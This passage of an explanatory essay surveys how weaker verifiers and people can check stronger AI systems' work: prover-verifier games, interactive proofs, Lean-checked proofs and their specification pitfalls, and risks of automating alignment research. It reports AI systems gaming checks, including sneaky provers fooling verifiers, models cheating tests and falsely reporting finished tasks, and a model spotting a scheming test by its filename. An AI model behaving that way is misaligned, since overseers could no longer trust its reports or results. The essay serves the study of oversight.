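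Sedoc and colleagues assume a prover that honestly defends its best answer. They say a prover that planned its answers to fool the verifier could defeat the method.

### Training a model to be checkable

In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI trained a prover to fool a verifier on grade-school mathematics problems. They began by rewarding a model only for right answers. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions became long and eventually almost unintelligible. Human contractors, who had 45 seconds to judge each solution, became slower and less accurate.

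The researchers then trained the model as a prover, alongside a much smaller verifier:

1. The verifier learns to score right solutions above wrong ones, using the answer key.
2. The prover, told to be "helpful", earns a reward for right solutions that the verifier scores highly.
3. The same prover, told to be "sneaky", earns a reward for wrong solutions that the verifier scores highly.
4. In the next round, a fresh verifier learns from a mixture that includes the earlier provers' solutions.

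In early rounds, the sneaky prover quickly found wrong solutions that the verifier scored as highly as right ones. As the rounds went on, it needed more and more training to do this, and its mistakes became subtler. In one case, it mistranslated a single phrase of the problem into an equation.

Kirchner and colleagues also trained separate provers only to attack the verifiers. A verifier whose initial training used a hundredth as much computing as the prover's resisted three kinds of attack after the initial round, for as long as the researchers ran them. A verifier with a thousandth as much stayed vulnerable to two kinds until the fourth round. This is progress, but a soundness theorem covers every attack, and the researchers say their three were far from a complete test.

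The verifier also had to be the right size. With a ten-thousandth of the prover's computing, training became unstable. A verifier as large as the prover didn't become more robust from round to round, perhaps because the sneaky prover could more easily predict its mistakes. (The researchers couldn't rule out poor training settings in either case.)

The contractors became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions, although the training had used only a small model as the verifier. They became less accurate at judging sneaky solutions, but this result comes from a pilot study that the researchers call potentially flawed in design. If the result holds up, it matters a great deal, because users don't know which kind of prover wrote the solution they are reading.

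Training a model to write checkable solutions also made it less accurate. In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) report 60% accuracy for Kirchner and colleagues' checkable model and 80% for the model trained only on right answers. They suggest using one model to solve the problem and another to rewrite the solution so that a small verifier can check it. In their tests on smaller models, accuracy was 57.0% for the solver, 56.9% for the rewritten solutions, and 22.3% for a prover trained much as in the 2024 study.

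The rewriting model has to keep the solver's answer, even when it is wrong. Kim and Lee therefore reward it for convincing explanations of right answers and penalise it for convincing explanations of wrong ones, which again requires the answer key. They didn't test whether people found the rewritten solutions easier to check.

### Letting the verifier learn what to ask

In Kirchner and colleagues' game, the prover sends one solution and the verifier scores it, much as in NP. In *Neural Interactive Proofs*, Hammond and Adam-Day (2024) trained verifiers to hold a conversation with the prover. They proved that if the verifier commits to a questioning method and the prover then responds as well as it can, the verifier does best with a method that is complete and sound, so the best strategies correspond to valid interactive proofs. But the theorem doesn't guarantee that training will find such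 a method.

The researchers began with pairs of graphs that had about ten vertices each. Some verifiers were too simple to tell on their own whether two graphs were isomorphic, but learned to do so with a prover, and these verifiers benefited most from the help. The researchers describe a simple method a verifier can learn, in which it picks a random vertex in one graph and asks the prover for a similar vertex in the other. These trained models clearly confirmed answers they couldn't work out themselves, though an ordinary computer program can match graphs of this size instantly.

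Their other task was to decide whether a Python program matched a written description. GPT-4o acted as the prover and the weaker GPT-4o-mini as the verifier. Half of the programs contained a subtle bug, typically made by changing about seven characters. After training, the best protocols beat a verifier trained alone by around 11%.

Much of that advantage may have come from a poor baseline. The training used only conversations in which the verifier had guessed correctly, which made the lone verifier increasingly reluctant to accept any program. When Hammond and Adam-Day replaced some of its guesses with the true answer, the lone verifier's accuracy rose sharply, while the protocols' accuracy changed little.

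The protocols did better on another measure, which is closer to soundness. The researchers ran the trained models ten times on each program and counted the programs that the verifier misjudged every time. Most protocols had fewer such programs than the lone verifier, and the revised training reduced the number further for every protocol. But ten runs against one trained prover don't establish a guarantee against all provers, and Hammond and Adam-Day warn readers not to treat their methods as guaranteeing safety.

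### A verifier that doesn't learn

Soundness holds again if only the prover is a trained model. In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers and prove to a fixed program that its answer was correct.

For example, the greatest common divisor of 1541 and 69 is 23. As proof, the model can supply the numbers 1 and −22. The verifier checks that 23 divides both 1541 and 69, and that 1 × 1541 − 22 × 69 = 23. Any number that divides both 1541 and 69 must also divide the left-hand side, and therefore 23, so no common divisor can be larger. This check rejects every wrong answer, however the prover was trained.

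| Training | Right answers | Right answers with a valid proof |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | – |
| Examples of proofs | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| The same, then rewards for accepted proofs | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Examples of proofs with intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

The model learned to give right answers much more easily than it learned to prove them. Kosoy's argument has a gap here because it assumes a generator that produces proofs. A user who accepts only proved answers from the last model in the table will reject 2.6% of answers that were right, but will never accept a wrong one. With the other trained verifiers, users know only how often the verifier has been right on average.

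The guarantee comes from a theorem about divisors and from the person who turned that theorem into a checking program. The verifier doesn't need the model in this case, because it could find greatest common divisors quickly itself with Euclid's algorithm. Amit and colleagues designed their training methods for any problem with an interactive proof, which could include problems the verifier can't solve. Each new kind of problem would need its own verifier and, with their present methods, its own model.

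### The answer key

In all these experiments, the researchers could find out which answers were right, even though the verifier couldn't. They needed to know this to score the verifier, and most of those who trained a verifier also needed it to assign rewards. People who want to supervise an AI system on a question that nobody has answered don't have an answer key.

Without an answer key, supervisors can't easily tell when questions are too hard for a verifier. The answers Haiku accepted were right more often than the ones it didn't accept on one test, and less often on another. Sedoc and colleagues describe the loss of this gap as a warning that doesn't depend on knowing the right answers. But measuring the gap means counting how many answers in each group are right, which requires the answer key. A supervisor could measure it on similar questions with known answers, but would then have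 to assume that the new questions are no harder for the verifier.

The choice of tasks also favours checking. Researchers pick mathematics, programming and multiple-choice questions because they can mark the answers exactly. Like problems in NP, these tasks come with a test of success that somebody has already worked out. Elasky and colleagues hope that critics could also help with research proposals, for instance by pointing out a hidden flaw in an experiment's design, but they leave this for future work.

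Kirchner and colleagues also tried rewarding the prover only for convincing the verifier, whether or not its solution was right. In the early rounds, the prover's accuracy eventually fell below 20% as it learned to exploit the verifier's mistakes. The researchers could see this because they had the correct answers, which they then used to train a new verifier on the convincing wrong solutions. The prover usually took longer to exploit the new verifier.

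## Does a formal specification settle whether the answer is right?

A formal specification is an evaluation predicate written in a language that a machine can apply, like the fixed program that checked greatest common divisors. If people agree on what they want and can write it this way, a computer can test any answer an AI system proposes, even to a question nobody has answered yet. Mathematics is a good place to see how well this works, because in 2026 AI systems proved hundreds of new theorems and supplied many of the proofs in a form a computer could check.

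### What a proof assistant checks

Lean is a leading proof assistant, a program for writing and checking proofs. A Lean file states a theorem and then gives a proof, which an AI system may have found by any method. Lean turns the proof into one long expression and passes it to the kernel, a small program that checks every inference. If one part of the expression proves A and another proves that A implies B, the kernel accepts the combination as a proof of B. If the second part instead proves that some other claim implies B, the kernel rejects the combination. The kernel is therefore a verifier, and the proof is the certificate it checks. Freer and Subramanian (2026), in *Lean*, describe this as a small trusted kernel that checks untrusted proofs.

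The kernel can also have faults. In August 2026, Lean's chief architect, Leo de Moura, published a post-mortem on a soundness bug. But de Moura (2026) points out in *Lean* that users can export a proof and check it with other programs. A false proof would then have to get past all of them. Six separate checkers accepted the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Claude produced in November, according to Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026).

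Readers also have to look for two simple tricks. Lean accepts the word "sorry" in place of a missing proof, though it gives a warning. It also lets an author add axioms, so someone who adds the Riemann hypothesis as an axiom can prove it in one line. Both tricks are easy to catch because Lean can list the axioms that a proof relies on.

By this point, a reader knows that the conclusion follows from the assumptions, but the statement may still not mean what the reader thinks it means. Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor warn other mathematicians about this in *A Beginner’s Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean*. Google DeepMind's *Formal Papers*, a catalogue of research that AI systems have translated into Lean, includes a similar notice that the kernel has checked the proofs but people still need to check that the statements are faithful to the originals.

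### When 2 − 3 equals 0

In Lean, the natural numbers are 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on, and subtracting one natural number from another has to give a natural number. Since −1 isn't a natural number, Lean's designers made 2 − 3 equal 0. Anyone who forgets this convention can write a statement that doesn't mean what they intended. The table compares three statements about all natural numbers a and b, using a = 2 and b = 3 as the example.

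| Statement | Ordinary arithmetic | Lean's natural numbers |
|---|---|---|
| (a − b) + b = a | True: −1 + 3 = 2 | False: 0 + 3 = 3 |
| (a − b) × (b − a) = 0 | False: −1 × 1 = −1 | True: 0 × 1 = 0 |
| a − b ≥ 0 | False: −1 is below 0 | True: 0 is at least 0 |

The first row is a nuisance, because something is true but Lean will reject every proof of it. The other two are more dangerous. Suppose a bank wants a proof that its software never lets customers withdraw more than they have, and a programmer writes this as "balance − withdrawal ≥ 0". With natural numbers, that holds for every pair, including a balance of 2 and a withdrawal of 3. The proof takes one line and the kernel rightly accepts it, but the software may still let customers withdraw more than they have. The programmer should have written "withdrawal ≤ balance", or used integers, where 2 − 3 is −1.

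Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean for mathematicians, gives a similar example from Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem is that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. The post states it in Lean for all natural numbers, which are easy to confuse with the positive whole numbers but include 0. The Lean statement is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still accepts it as a meaningful statement, and the mistake is harmless only because nobody could ever prove the statement.

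Trying to prove a formal statement partly tests whether it correctly translates the original claim. The attempt exposes false translations, but not true ones that are too weak. That is worrying if the same AI system writes both the statement and the proof, because training that rewards accepted proofs also rewards statements that are easier to prove.

### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an internal model, containing the 372 results that Aaronson wrote about. It withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction used in the other two. It also reports that OpenAI revised 14 more manuscripts, in some cases correcting the statements as well as the proofs.

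About 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code, and Xena notes that the three withdrawn ones had none. This is expected, since Lean's kernel would have rejected a step with the wrong sign, but it is weak evidence by itself. All three withdrawals trace back to one error, and a single error placed at random had about a 55% chance of landing in a manuscript without code. The way the kernel works is a much better reason to trust the checked proofs.

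In its notes to the collection, quoted in *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), OpenAI warns that some of the results without Lean code could have problems. Even among the 290 theorems with Lean code, about 38 had code that didn't state the paper's main theorem, let alone prove it. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra question open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only one of the paper's corollaries. OpenAI had never claimed otherwise, but a reader who assumed that a paper's Lean code checked its main result would have been wrong about 13% of the time.

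Something similar happened with the disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Anthropic announced on the same day as OpenAI. OpenAI's Lean proof covers a weaker theorem than the one OpenAI announced, according to Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026). According to Anthropic's paper, AI models compared its Lean proof with the printed one, and other copies of the models that wrote the Lean proof reviewed it. Copies can find a slip that one of them made by chance, but they are poorly suited to checking a translation, since a model that misunderstands a definition will probably misunderstand it again when asked to check.

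People may also make claims about a theorem that no kernel checks, such as that its proof is new. Novaknown reports that of 32 AI solutions to Paul Erdős's math problems that the mathematician Terence Tao tracked, 14 turned out to be in earlier papers. Those 14 proofs could all be valid, but they weren't new, and nobody had put novelty into the specification.

### Who has read the definitions?

In September 2026, Anthropic released the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Claude wrote it in 11 days, and it has 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026). At 50 lines a page, it would fill 260,000 pages, 13 times Wigderson's estimate. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London who had been leading a human effort to formalize the theorem, tried to run the check and ran out of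 memory. He would not vouch for the proof until Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

A person can learn what the kernel confirmed without reading those 13 million lines. They only need to read a statement a line or two long and know what its symbols mean in Lean. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is longer still, at 17.4 million lines, and Novaknown reports that no human has read it and that nobody can explain why it works. But the hypothesis fits in a sentence, and any mathematician who knows the subject and can read Lean could compare that sentence with the formal version.

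Other theorems are much harder to read. The classification of finite simple groups lists the basic building blocks of all finite symmetries: several infinite families, plus 26 "sporadic" groups that fit no family. The company Axiom announced a Lean proof of it in 2026. The statement relies on about 5,600 lines of definitions, inside an AI-written library of more than 250,000 lines. When Xena published its post in November, Buzzard had not yet met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions of the sporadic groups carefully.

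He thought that by far the strongest evidence for the definitions was that Axiom's system had proved the theorem from them. If someone had garbled the definition of one sporadic group, the real group would be missing from the list, the theorem would be false, and no proof would exist. But if someone had defined "sporadic" so loosely that it covered every simple group, the theorem would be trivially true. A successful proof is therefore strong evidence that the definitions leave nothing out, but it hardly tests whether they include too much, so a human reader with limited time should look for definitions that are too broad.

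Mathematicians normally rely on Mathlib, Lean's main library, whose definitions human experts have checked. Where Mathlib lacks a concept, somebody has to define it. One recent attempt just to *state* the Hodge conjecture, an open problem in geometry, needed over 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib. Buzzard and six other Lean experts object to recent calls to formalise all of mathematics as quickly as possible. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) say that doing it badly would probably cause lasting damage. One danger is that a faulty definition in a shared library affects every theorem later built on it.

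### A counterexample in Hilbert space

The invariant subspace problem shows what a careful check of a statement involves. A Hilbert space has lengths and angles, as ordinary space does, but it may have infinitely many dimensions. A bounded linear operator is a rule that moves the points of the space, respects addition and scaling, and never stretches a length by more than some fixed factor. A subspace is invariant if the rule never moves a point out of it. For example, a globe's axis is invariant when the globe turns.

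Mathematicians wanted to know whether every such operator on an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space (with a technical condition on its size) has a closed invariant subspace other than the origin and the whole space. A subspace is closed if, whenever points in it approach a limit, the limit is in it too. On 2 December 2026 Anthropic published a proof by Claude that the answer is no, based on an operator Claude had constructed with no such subspace. Anthropic's researchers read and confirmed the argument, which came with 3,753 lines of Lean.

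Two small changes to the statement would have made it worthless or impossible:

- *Replace "Hilbert" with "Banach".* Banach spaces have lengths but need not have angles. Per Enflo and Charles Read had already constructed such operators on Banach spaces in the 1980s, so a valid proof would have settled nothing new.
- *Drop the word "closed".* The statement then becomes false. Take any point except the origin, apply the operator again and again, and collect all the finite sums of multiples of the results. That collection is always invariant, and it is too small to fill the space.

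Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) tested for both. The auditors traced each term in the Lean statement back to Mathlib's definitions and confirmed that the space was a Hilbert space. They wrote their own version of the statement using only Mathlib's terms and showed that the proof covered that version too. They also deleted "closed" from a copy of the statement, and Lean rejected the proof, as it should. Three kernels, each written in a different programming language, accepted the original proof, which used only Lean's three standard axioms.

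The auditors could have done all of this without knowing how Claude's operator works, but they needed enough familiarity with the subject and its history to know that "Hilbert" and "closed" were the words that mattered. A competent Lean programmer who had never heard of Enflo or Read might have confirmed a statement about Banach spaces without suspecting that anything was wrong.

The formal proof also settled a disagreement. In 2023 Enflo and another mathematician, Charles Neville, had each posted a paper claiming the opposite, that every such operator has a closed invariant subspace. Readers would have had to judge the arguments to choose between those papers and an ordinary written proof, but with the Lean proof they only have to be satisfied with a handful of definitions. The understanding of why the construction works came from a separate explanation by the mathematician Cătălin Badea.

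### Writing down what a program should do

Programmers can use the same tools to prove that software meets a specification. Wentworth doubts that this helps much with code someone else wrote. He thinks that stating what he wants in a formal language would take at least as much work as writing the code, and that a good security expert would still distrust the assumptions behind the proof.

For example, a first attempt at specifying how to sort a list might be "the output is in increasing order", but a program that always returns an empty list meets that specification. The specification also has to require that the output contain the same items as the input, each the same number of times. With that requirement added, it is about as long as a simple sorting program, and a person could get it wrong in about as many ways.

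VeriEquivBench, a collection of 2,389 programming problems, can catch specifications that are too weak without comparing them with an expert's correct version. It tests whether the specification and the program are equivalent, meaning that the specification allows only the program's output. Given the list 3, 1, 2, a sorting program returns 1, 2, 3, but the first specification would also allow an empty list or the list 5, 9, so it fails the test. The corrected version passes.

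A machine can check a program against a specification, which is useful, but the check only compares two formal objects with each other. Suppose a customer wants a list of names sorted by surname, and an AI system writes both a program and a specification that sort by first name. The two are equivalent, and only somebody who knows what the customer asked for can see that both are wrong.

Wentworth's point about effort is weaker when the method is complicated and the goal is simple. De Moura describes how a general-purpose AI system converted zlib, a widely used compression library, into Lean and proved the code correct for every possible input. An obvious requirement for compression is that compressing a file and then decompressing the result gives back the original file. Anyone can read that sentence, and it could save them from reading a great deal of code.

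Even here something is missing, because a program that leaves every file unchanged also meets the requirement. People would soon notice, but only because they can see that the files aren't getting smaller. A proof that a login program accepts only the right password doesn't normally cover how long the program takes to reject a wrong one, and an attacker may be able to work out the password from those times. The proof is still correct, but the attack uses timing, which the proof's author didn't think to mention. Wentworth's security expert would worry about this sort of unstated assumption.

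An app for ordinary customers seems closer to Wentworth's picture than to the compression library. It has hundreds of small requirements, and few follow from the others, so its specification may well be as long as its code.

### When the answer key is wrong

The simplest formal specification is a list of right answers. *TheoPhysEval* (2026) tested AI agents on unpublished research problems in theoretical physics, using a program that checked only the final answers. If the expert who worked out a listed answer made a mistake, such a program will mark a right answer wrong.

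This will happen more often as models improve. Suppose that an answer key is wrong on four questions in 100, and that a wrong answer never happens to match it. If a model gets 60% of the questions right, the key will mark about 42 of its answers wrong, and about two of those will be right. If a model gets 98% right, the key will mark about six wrong, and about four of those will be right. So when a weak model's answer doesn't match the key, the model is almost always wrong, but when a strong model's answer doesn't match, the error is more likely to be in the key.

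Checking the mismatches doesn't find every fault either. If the expert and the model both drop the same factor of two, their answers match, so the program marks the model's answer right and nobody has a reason to recheck it.

Correcting an answer key takes more insight than correcting a theorem's statement. To find out whether the expert or the model was right, someone has to redo the physics or follow one of the two derivations closely enough to see where it fails. Either way, they have to find the answer or at least see why it is right. A reader can compare the formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis with the original without knowing how to prove it, because the statement describes what counts as a proof without containing one. So where people have a choice, it is safer to specify the conditions a right answer must meet than to list the answers.

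### Knowing the subject and knowing the language

A formal specification still demands the third kind of insight, having the concepts that state what counts as right. How much it demands varies widely. For Fermat's Last Theorem, a reader needs to know school arithmetic and that Lean counts 0 as a natural number. For the classification of finite simple groups, a reader needs to know the 26 sporadic groups well enough to recognise their definitions in code. Neither reader has to be able to invent the concepts, which makes the task considerably easier, since mathematicians took decades to discover the sporadic groups.

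Few people know both the subject and the formal language. Dmitriy Traytel, an expert on the proof assistant Isabelle, asked Claude to formalise a theorem in financial mathematics from a paper that his second cousin had co-written. The formalisation took Claude three weeks and over 100,000 lines. In *A Summer with Claude and Relative Arbitrage*, Traytel (2026) calls himself "quite clueless" about the field, and the main theorem is complicated to state. He could be sure that Isabelle had accepted a proof, but his cousin was better placed to judge whether it proved the right theorem. His cousin, though, would have needed help to read the code. Together they knew enough to check the statement, and supervisors could divide the work in the same way.

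AI critics could also help. The person who wrote the statement of Fermat's theorem may have missed the flaw in it, but anyone can see it once someone points out that 0³ + 0³ = 0³. This fits Christiano's claim that flaws are easier to confirm than to find. Confirming this one still takes a little more than arithmetic, because the reader has to know that Fermat was talking about positive numbers.

No critic could *prove* that a translation has no flaws, because a proof would have to compare the formal statement with what people meant, which isn't a formal object. Writing that meaning down more exactly produces a second specification, which somebody also has to check. A second specification can still be worth writing. If two people translate a theorem into Lean independently and then prove that their versions are equivalent, the only mistakes left are those that both of them made.

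## What if there is no agreed test of a correct answer?

Two people who translate Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean can compare their versions because both know what the theorem means. They couldn't do this for the question of which refrigerator best serves a buyer's long-term values, because it has no agreed meaning. That question becomes a problem in complexity theory, and so can be easy or hard, only when someone supplies an evaluation predicate, a rule that defines which answers are correct.

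More computing power doesn't help, because nobody can say what the computer should calculate. If the buyer could write a fast program to score every refrigerator, the problem would be in P and easy to solve. In a shop with 200 models, the buyer would run the program 200 times and pick the model with the highest score. All the difficulty is in writing the program, which takes the kind of insight the theorems assume somebody already has.

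People choose refrigerators and judge essays, job candidates and research plans without any such program. How far they can trust their judgement of a stronger party's work depends on why they lack one.

Sometimes people recognise success reliably but can't state the rule they use. Almost anyone can tell whether a photograph shows a bus, for example, and the lawyer who can judge any clause of a contract is in the same position. The protocols that treat a judge as an oracle suit this situation well.

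People can also agree and be wrong. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted that light travels through a medium called the luminiferous aether. They gave up the idea only after Albert Michelson and Edward Morley's 1887 experiment and Einstein's 1905 theory of special relativity. An oracle's answers are correct by definition, so a protocol that uses human judges as its oracle can't detect a mistake they all share.

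In other cases people disagree, so there is no single judge to consult. A protocol can still estimate what share of people would accept an answer, as in the debate about studies of caffeine. But that share measures opinion, and a research plan that three quarters of experts like may still fail.

### Do people need a good definition first?

In 2022 Wentworth and Christiano argued about how much this matters for alignment research. Wentworth started from Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops tracking what people care about once somebody tries hard enough to score well on it. A school judged on exam results, for instance, may teach pupils to pass exams and little else. Wentworth thought evaluation is no easier than generation where Goodhart's law is the main difficulty.

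Christiano replied that this depends on the subject. In mathematics, physics and computer science, he thought recognising a good idea was far easier than having one, even when nobody has stated a theorem formally. He thought the difference was small in some other subjects, where everything depends on complicated judgements and searching for clever arguments achieves little. He put alignment somewhere in the middle, with some kinds of work much easier to evaluate than others.

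Wentworth attributed the pattern to robust formulations, meaning exact definitions that still capture the intended idea when somebody searches hard for exceptions. Mathematics, physics and computer science are the subjects where people have found them. Even in physics, he said, evaluation isn't easy without one. Alignment researchers don't yet have robust formulations of their central concepts, and Wentworth saw finding them as the purpose of foundational research on agency.

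Christiano didn't accept that evaluation is easy only where robust formulations exist. He added that people can recognise a robust formulation much more easily than they can invent one. Recognising one can be easier even if it takes real effort.

Buses are a counterexample to Wentworth's claim as it stands, since people recognise them without any robust formulation of what a bus is. His claim is more plausible when somebody is trying to fool the judge. If an AI system searched a billion images for the one most likely to make people see a bus that isn't there, people's good record on holiday photographs would tell us little about how well they would judge that image. An exact definition doesn't make people reliable by itself, either. Mathematicians knew exactly what it meant to colour a map with four colours, but they still accepted Kempe's faulty proof for eleven years.

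The faulty specification of sorting supports Christiano's view. Once someone points out that a program that always returns an empty list satisfies the specification, anybody can see the fault and that the corrected version removes it.

Philosophy is a harder case. Many philosophers were content to define knowledge as justified true belief until Edmund Gettier published counterexamples in 1963. Someone who glances at a stopped clock that happens to show the right time has a justified true belief about the time, but most people wouldn't say they *know* it. Readers can follow such a case in a minute, though it took a long time for anyone to write one down. Since Gettier, philosophers have proposed many better definitions but haven't agreed on any of them. As with flaws in software, it has been easier to recognise that a definition fails than that one succeeds.

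Christiano is probably right that recognising a good formulation is easier than inventing it, but a supervisor also needs to be able to recognise one in the time available. If a definition of honesty took ten years to invent and one year to assess properly, a supervisor with a week to decide would still have to accept it largely on trust.

### Mistakes that reviewers are likely to miss

In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at AISI apply these worries to a plan in which AI systems do more and more of the research on making their successors safe. Each generation helps to produce an overall safety assessment of the next, which estimates the probability that the new system isn't scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden goal). They argue that such an assessment could be badly wrong even if none of the AIs doing the research is trying to deceive anyone.

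Bowkis and colleagues follow Leike in placing tasks on a scale from crisp to fuzzy. A crisp task has clear criteria on which experts agree, such as proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment. A fuzzy task lacks such criteria. Spotting a bus is fuzzy by this definition, but people do it well, so they can supervise an AI system that does it. Bowkis and colleagues worry about fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically flawed.

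One such task is deciding what a safety test means. Researchers can't put a powerful system in charge of something dangerous and wait to see whether it misbehaves. They have to use substitutes, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models, and judge how much they can infer from the results about the powerful system. Even work that looks well defined requires such judgements. An AI system that searches another system for bad behaviour must decide which behaviours to look for, how to set up a realistic test, and how to interpret what it finds.

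Training on human approval could then make the remaining mistakes harder to catch. Suppose an AI system makes 100 mistakes, 50 obvious and 50 subtle. Reviewers catch 90% of the obvious ones and 10% of the subtle ones, so they catch 50 and miss 50. If training removes each kind of mistake in proportion to how often reviewers catch it, 5 obvious mistakes and 45 subtle ones remain. Reviewers now catch about 9 and miss about 41. The system seems more than five times as reliable to them, but they miss only about 18% fewer mistakes.

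AI systems may also make mistakes that people wouldn't think to look for. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an AI system that writes a test of whether another model is scheming and saves it as "scheming_test.py". The other model could detect the test from the filename. A human researcher would be unlikely to choose that name, so a reviewer might not check for it.

Some current mistakes are easy to catch. When developers gave Claude Opus 4.7 impossible coding tasks, it tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing such tasks in 29% of samples. But the developers could measure this only because they knew the tasks were impossible, so any report of success had to be false. Nobody has a comparable measurement for judgements about what an experiment implies. Bowkis and colleagues give a plausible argument, based on how training works, that AI systems would get some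 of these judgements wrong, but they don't estimate how often.

They also expect that some arguments for the safety of very capable systems may be too hard for humans to understand. Such an argument might use unfamiliar concepts, or rules of thumb that a system learned from more data than anyone could read. A customer who commissions an app without knowing quite what they want has a mild version of this problem, because they may not know which questions to ask and so depend on the programmer to suggest them. An honest programmer can help a great deal, but the customer then relies on the programmer for both the app and the standard for judging it.

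Scientists have often made bad judgements and corrected them later, as they did with the aether. This works best where experiments are easy and a mistake does limited harm. If people wrongly conclude that a powerful system is safe, they may deploy it before anyone discovers the error. Bowkis and colleagues therefore think AI systems need to do these fuzzy tasks well the first time, and don't think anyone yet knows how to train them to.

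### Ten papers that share an assumption

An overall assessment can also be wrong even when each piece of research behind it is reasonable. Suppose that ten papers conclude that a new system isn't scheming, and that each has a 20% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. But all ten may rely on the same theory of how AI systems behave, and would all be wrong if it were false. If there is a 5% chance that the theory is false, the chance that all ten papers are wrong is at least 5%, almost half a million times as high.

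Human research has this problem too, because colleagues share methods and assumptions. Bowkis and colleagues expect it to be worse with AI researchers, since copies of one model share their training as well. AI systems can also produce far more papers, so there are more connections that reviewers could miss.

Comparing the papers two at a time may not reveal the connection. For example, suppose someone tosses two coins and makes three statements: the first coin landed heads, the second coin landed heads, and the coins match. Knowing whether one statement is true doesn't help someone judge either of the others, but knowing whether two are true is enough to work out the third.

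Having an AI system pick out the few papers that matter most doesn't solve the problem either. It leaves fewer connections to consider, but people then have to trust the system's judgement about which papers matter.

Debate relies on a person answering the final small question correctly. In a safety assessment, that question might be how much an experiment on a deliberately flawed model reveals about a new system, and experts could disagree about the answer. Bowkis and colleagues think dividing up the work is still useful if people can judge each part better than they can judge the whole. Whether people can do this in safety research is an open question. Bowkis and colleagues also think existing protocols have no satisfactory way to put the parts back together when the uncertainties are connected.

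### Starting with research that people can test

Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, is more hopeful, because he thinks people could begin with the research that is easiest to evaluate. He distinguishes three sorts:

- *Number-go-up research*, where people check whether a measurement has improved.
- *Normal science*, where they ask whether an experiment was sound, whether a hypothesis fits the data, or whether the mathematics is right.
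- *Conceptual research*, such as philosophy or forecasting the distant future, where they can only think about the work and argue.

Carlsmith classifies research by how people evaluate it, not by how it was produced. Einstein's relativity was a great conceptual advance, but Carlsmith doesn't count it as conceptual research, because physicists could check its mathematics and test its predictions. He thinks people have a good record of evaluating normal science and a much weaker one with conceptual research, where disagreements tend to persist.

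Much alignment research involves experiments on AI models, which Carlsmith counts as normal science. He proposes automating that work first, then using a great deal of it to find better ways of evaluating the field's conceptual work. For example, researchers could keep recent results in string theory out of an AI system's training data, then see whether physicists from other fields, who can't judge string theory well themselves, can use the system to reproduce those results. They could also plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments, find people who miss them, and test which kinds of AI help let those people spot them.

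Carlsmith also distinguishes evaluating a piece of work from evaluating the process that produced it. A detective may believe Bob's alibi because it is detailed and consistent, but these qualities are good evidence only if Bob couldn't have invented such a story. A manager may be able to catch an employee's accidental bugs but not bugs the employee has hidden. The manager can still rely on the code if they have other good reasons to think the employee is honest.

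People who read a colleague's work usually have good evidence that the colleague was trying to get it right. As Carlsmith notes, they may not have this evidence about an AI system, so they may have to examine its work more closely. This weakens one of Leike's arguments in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*. Leike pointed out that if alignment research were no easier to evaluate than to do, human researchers would have the same problem. Someone who solved alignment couldn't convince anyone else, and every developer would have to solve it again.

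People can get evidence about a system by studying how its abilities carry over from easier problems to harder ones. Suppose people can mark physics problems at levels 1 and 2 but not at level 3. They could train a system on level 1, test it on level 2, and use the result to predict how it would do on level 3.

Bowkis and colleagues doubt that people can rely on such predictions yet. They give the example of training a system to predict the results of existing honesty tests, in the hope that it will learn to design a good new test. If the existing tests don't measure honesty well, the system may learn to predict their results without learning anything useful about honesty. People can't directly measure how well the training carried over, because they would need to be able to judge the new test.

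Carlsmith accepts part of this. He says that behavioural evidence would fail if a scheming system manipulated it, and that combining many results into a safety case is partly a conceptual task. He is cautiously optimistic that people could do this without much AI help for systems about as good as the best human researchers. Bowkis and colleagues are concerned with a longer chain of systems that ends in superintelligence, so they disagree with him less than it might seem. Starting with testable research is sensible on either view, but at some point people would have to act on a judgement that no experiment had tested.

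frmsaul (2026) observes in *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* that even if AI systems did every task that involves raising a number, people would still have to choose which numbers are worth raising. It is especially hard to measure whether a safety technique will keep working on smarter models.

### What agreement between reviewers shows

Leike's evidence that people can judge research quickly comes from NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. In 2014 and 2021, the organisers had two committees independently review some of the same papers, and the committees made the same decision on 77% of them. Leike calls this "incredibly high", given how much less work reviewing takes than writing. Leike estimates that a paper takes over 1,000 hours to write and 12 hours to review, with four reviews of three hours each.

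Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, cite the same experiments as evidence that reviewing is unreliable. They report that about half of the accepted papers would have failed if the process had been repeated. The two figures are compatible. Suppose that each committee accepts 250 papers out of 1,000:

| | Second committee accepts | Second committee rejects |
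|---|---|---|
| First committee accepts | 135 | 115 |
| First committee rejects | 115 | 635 |

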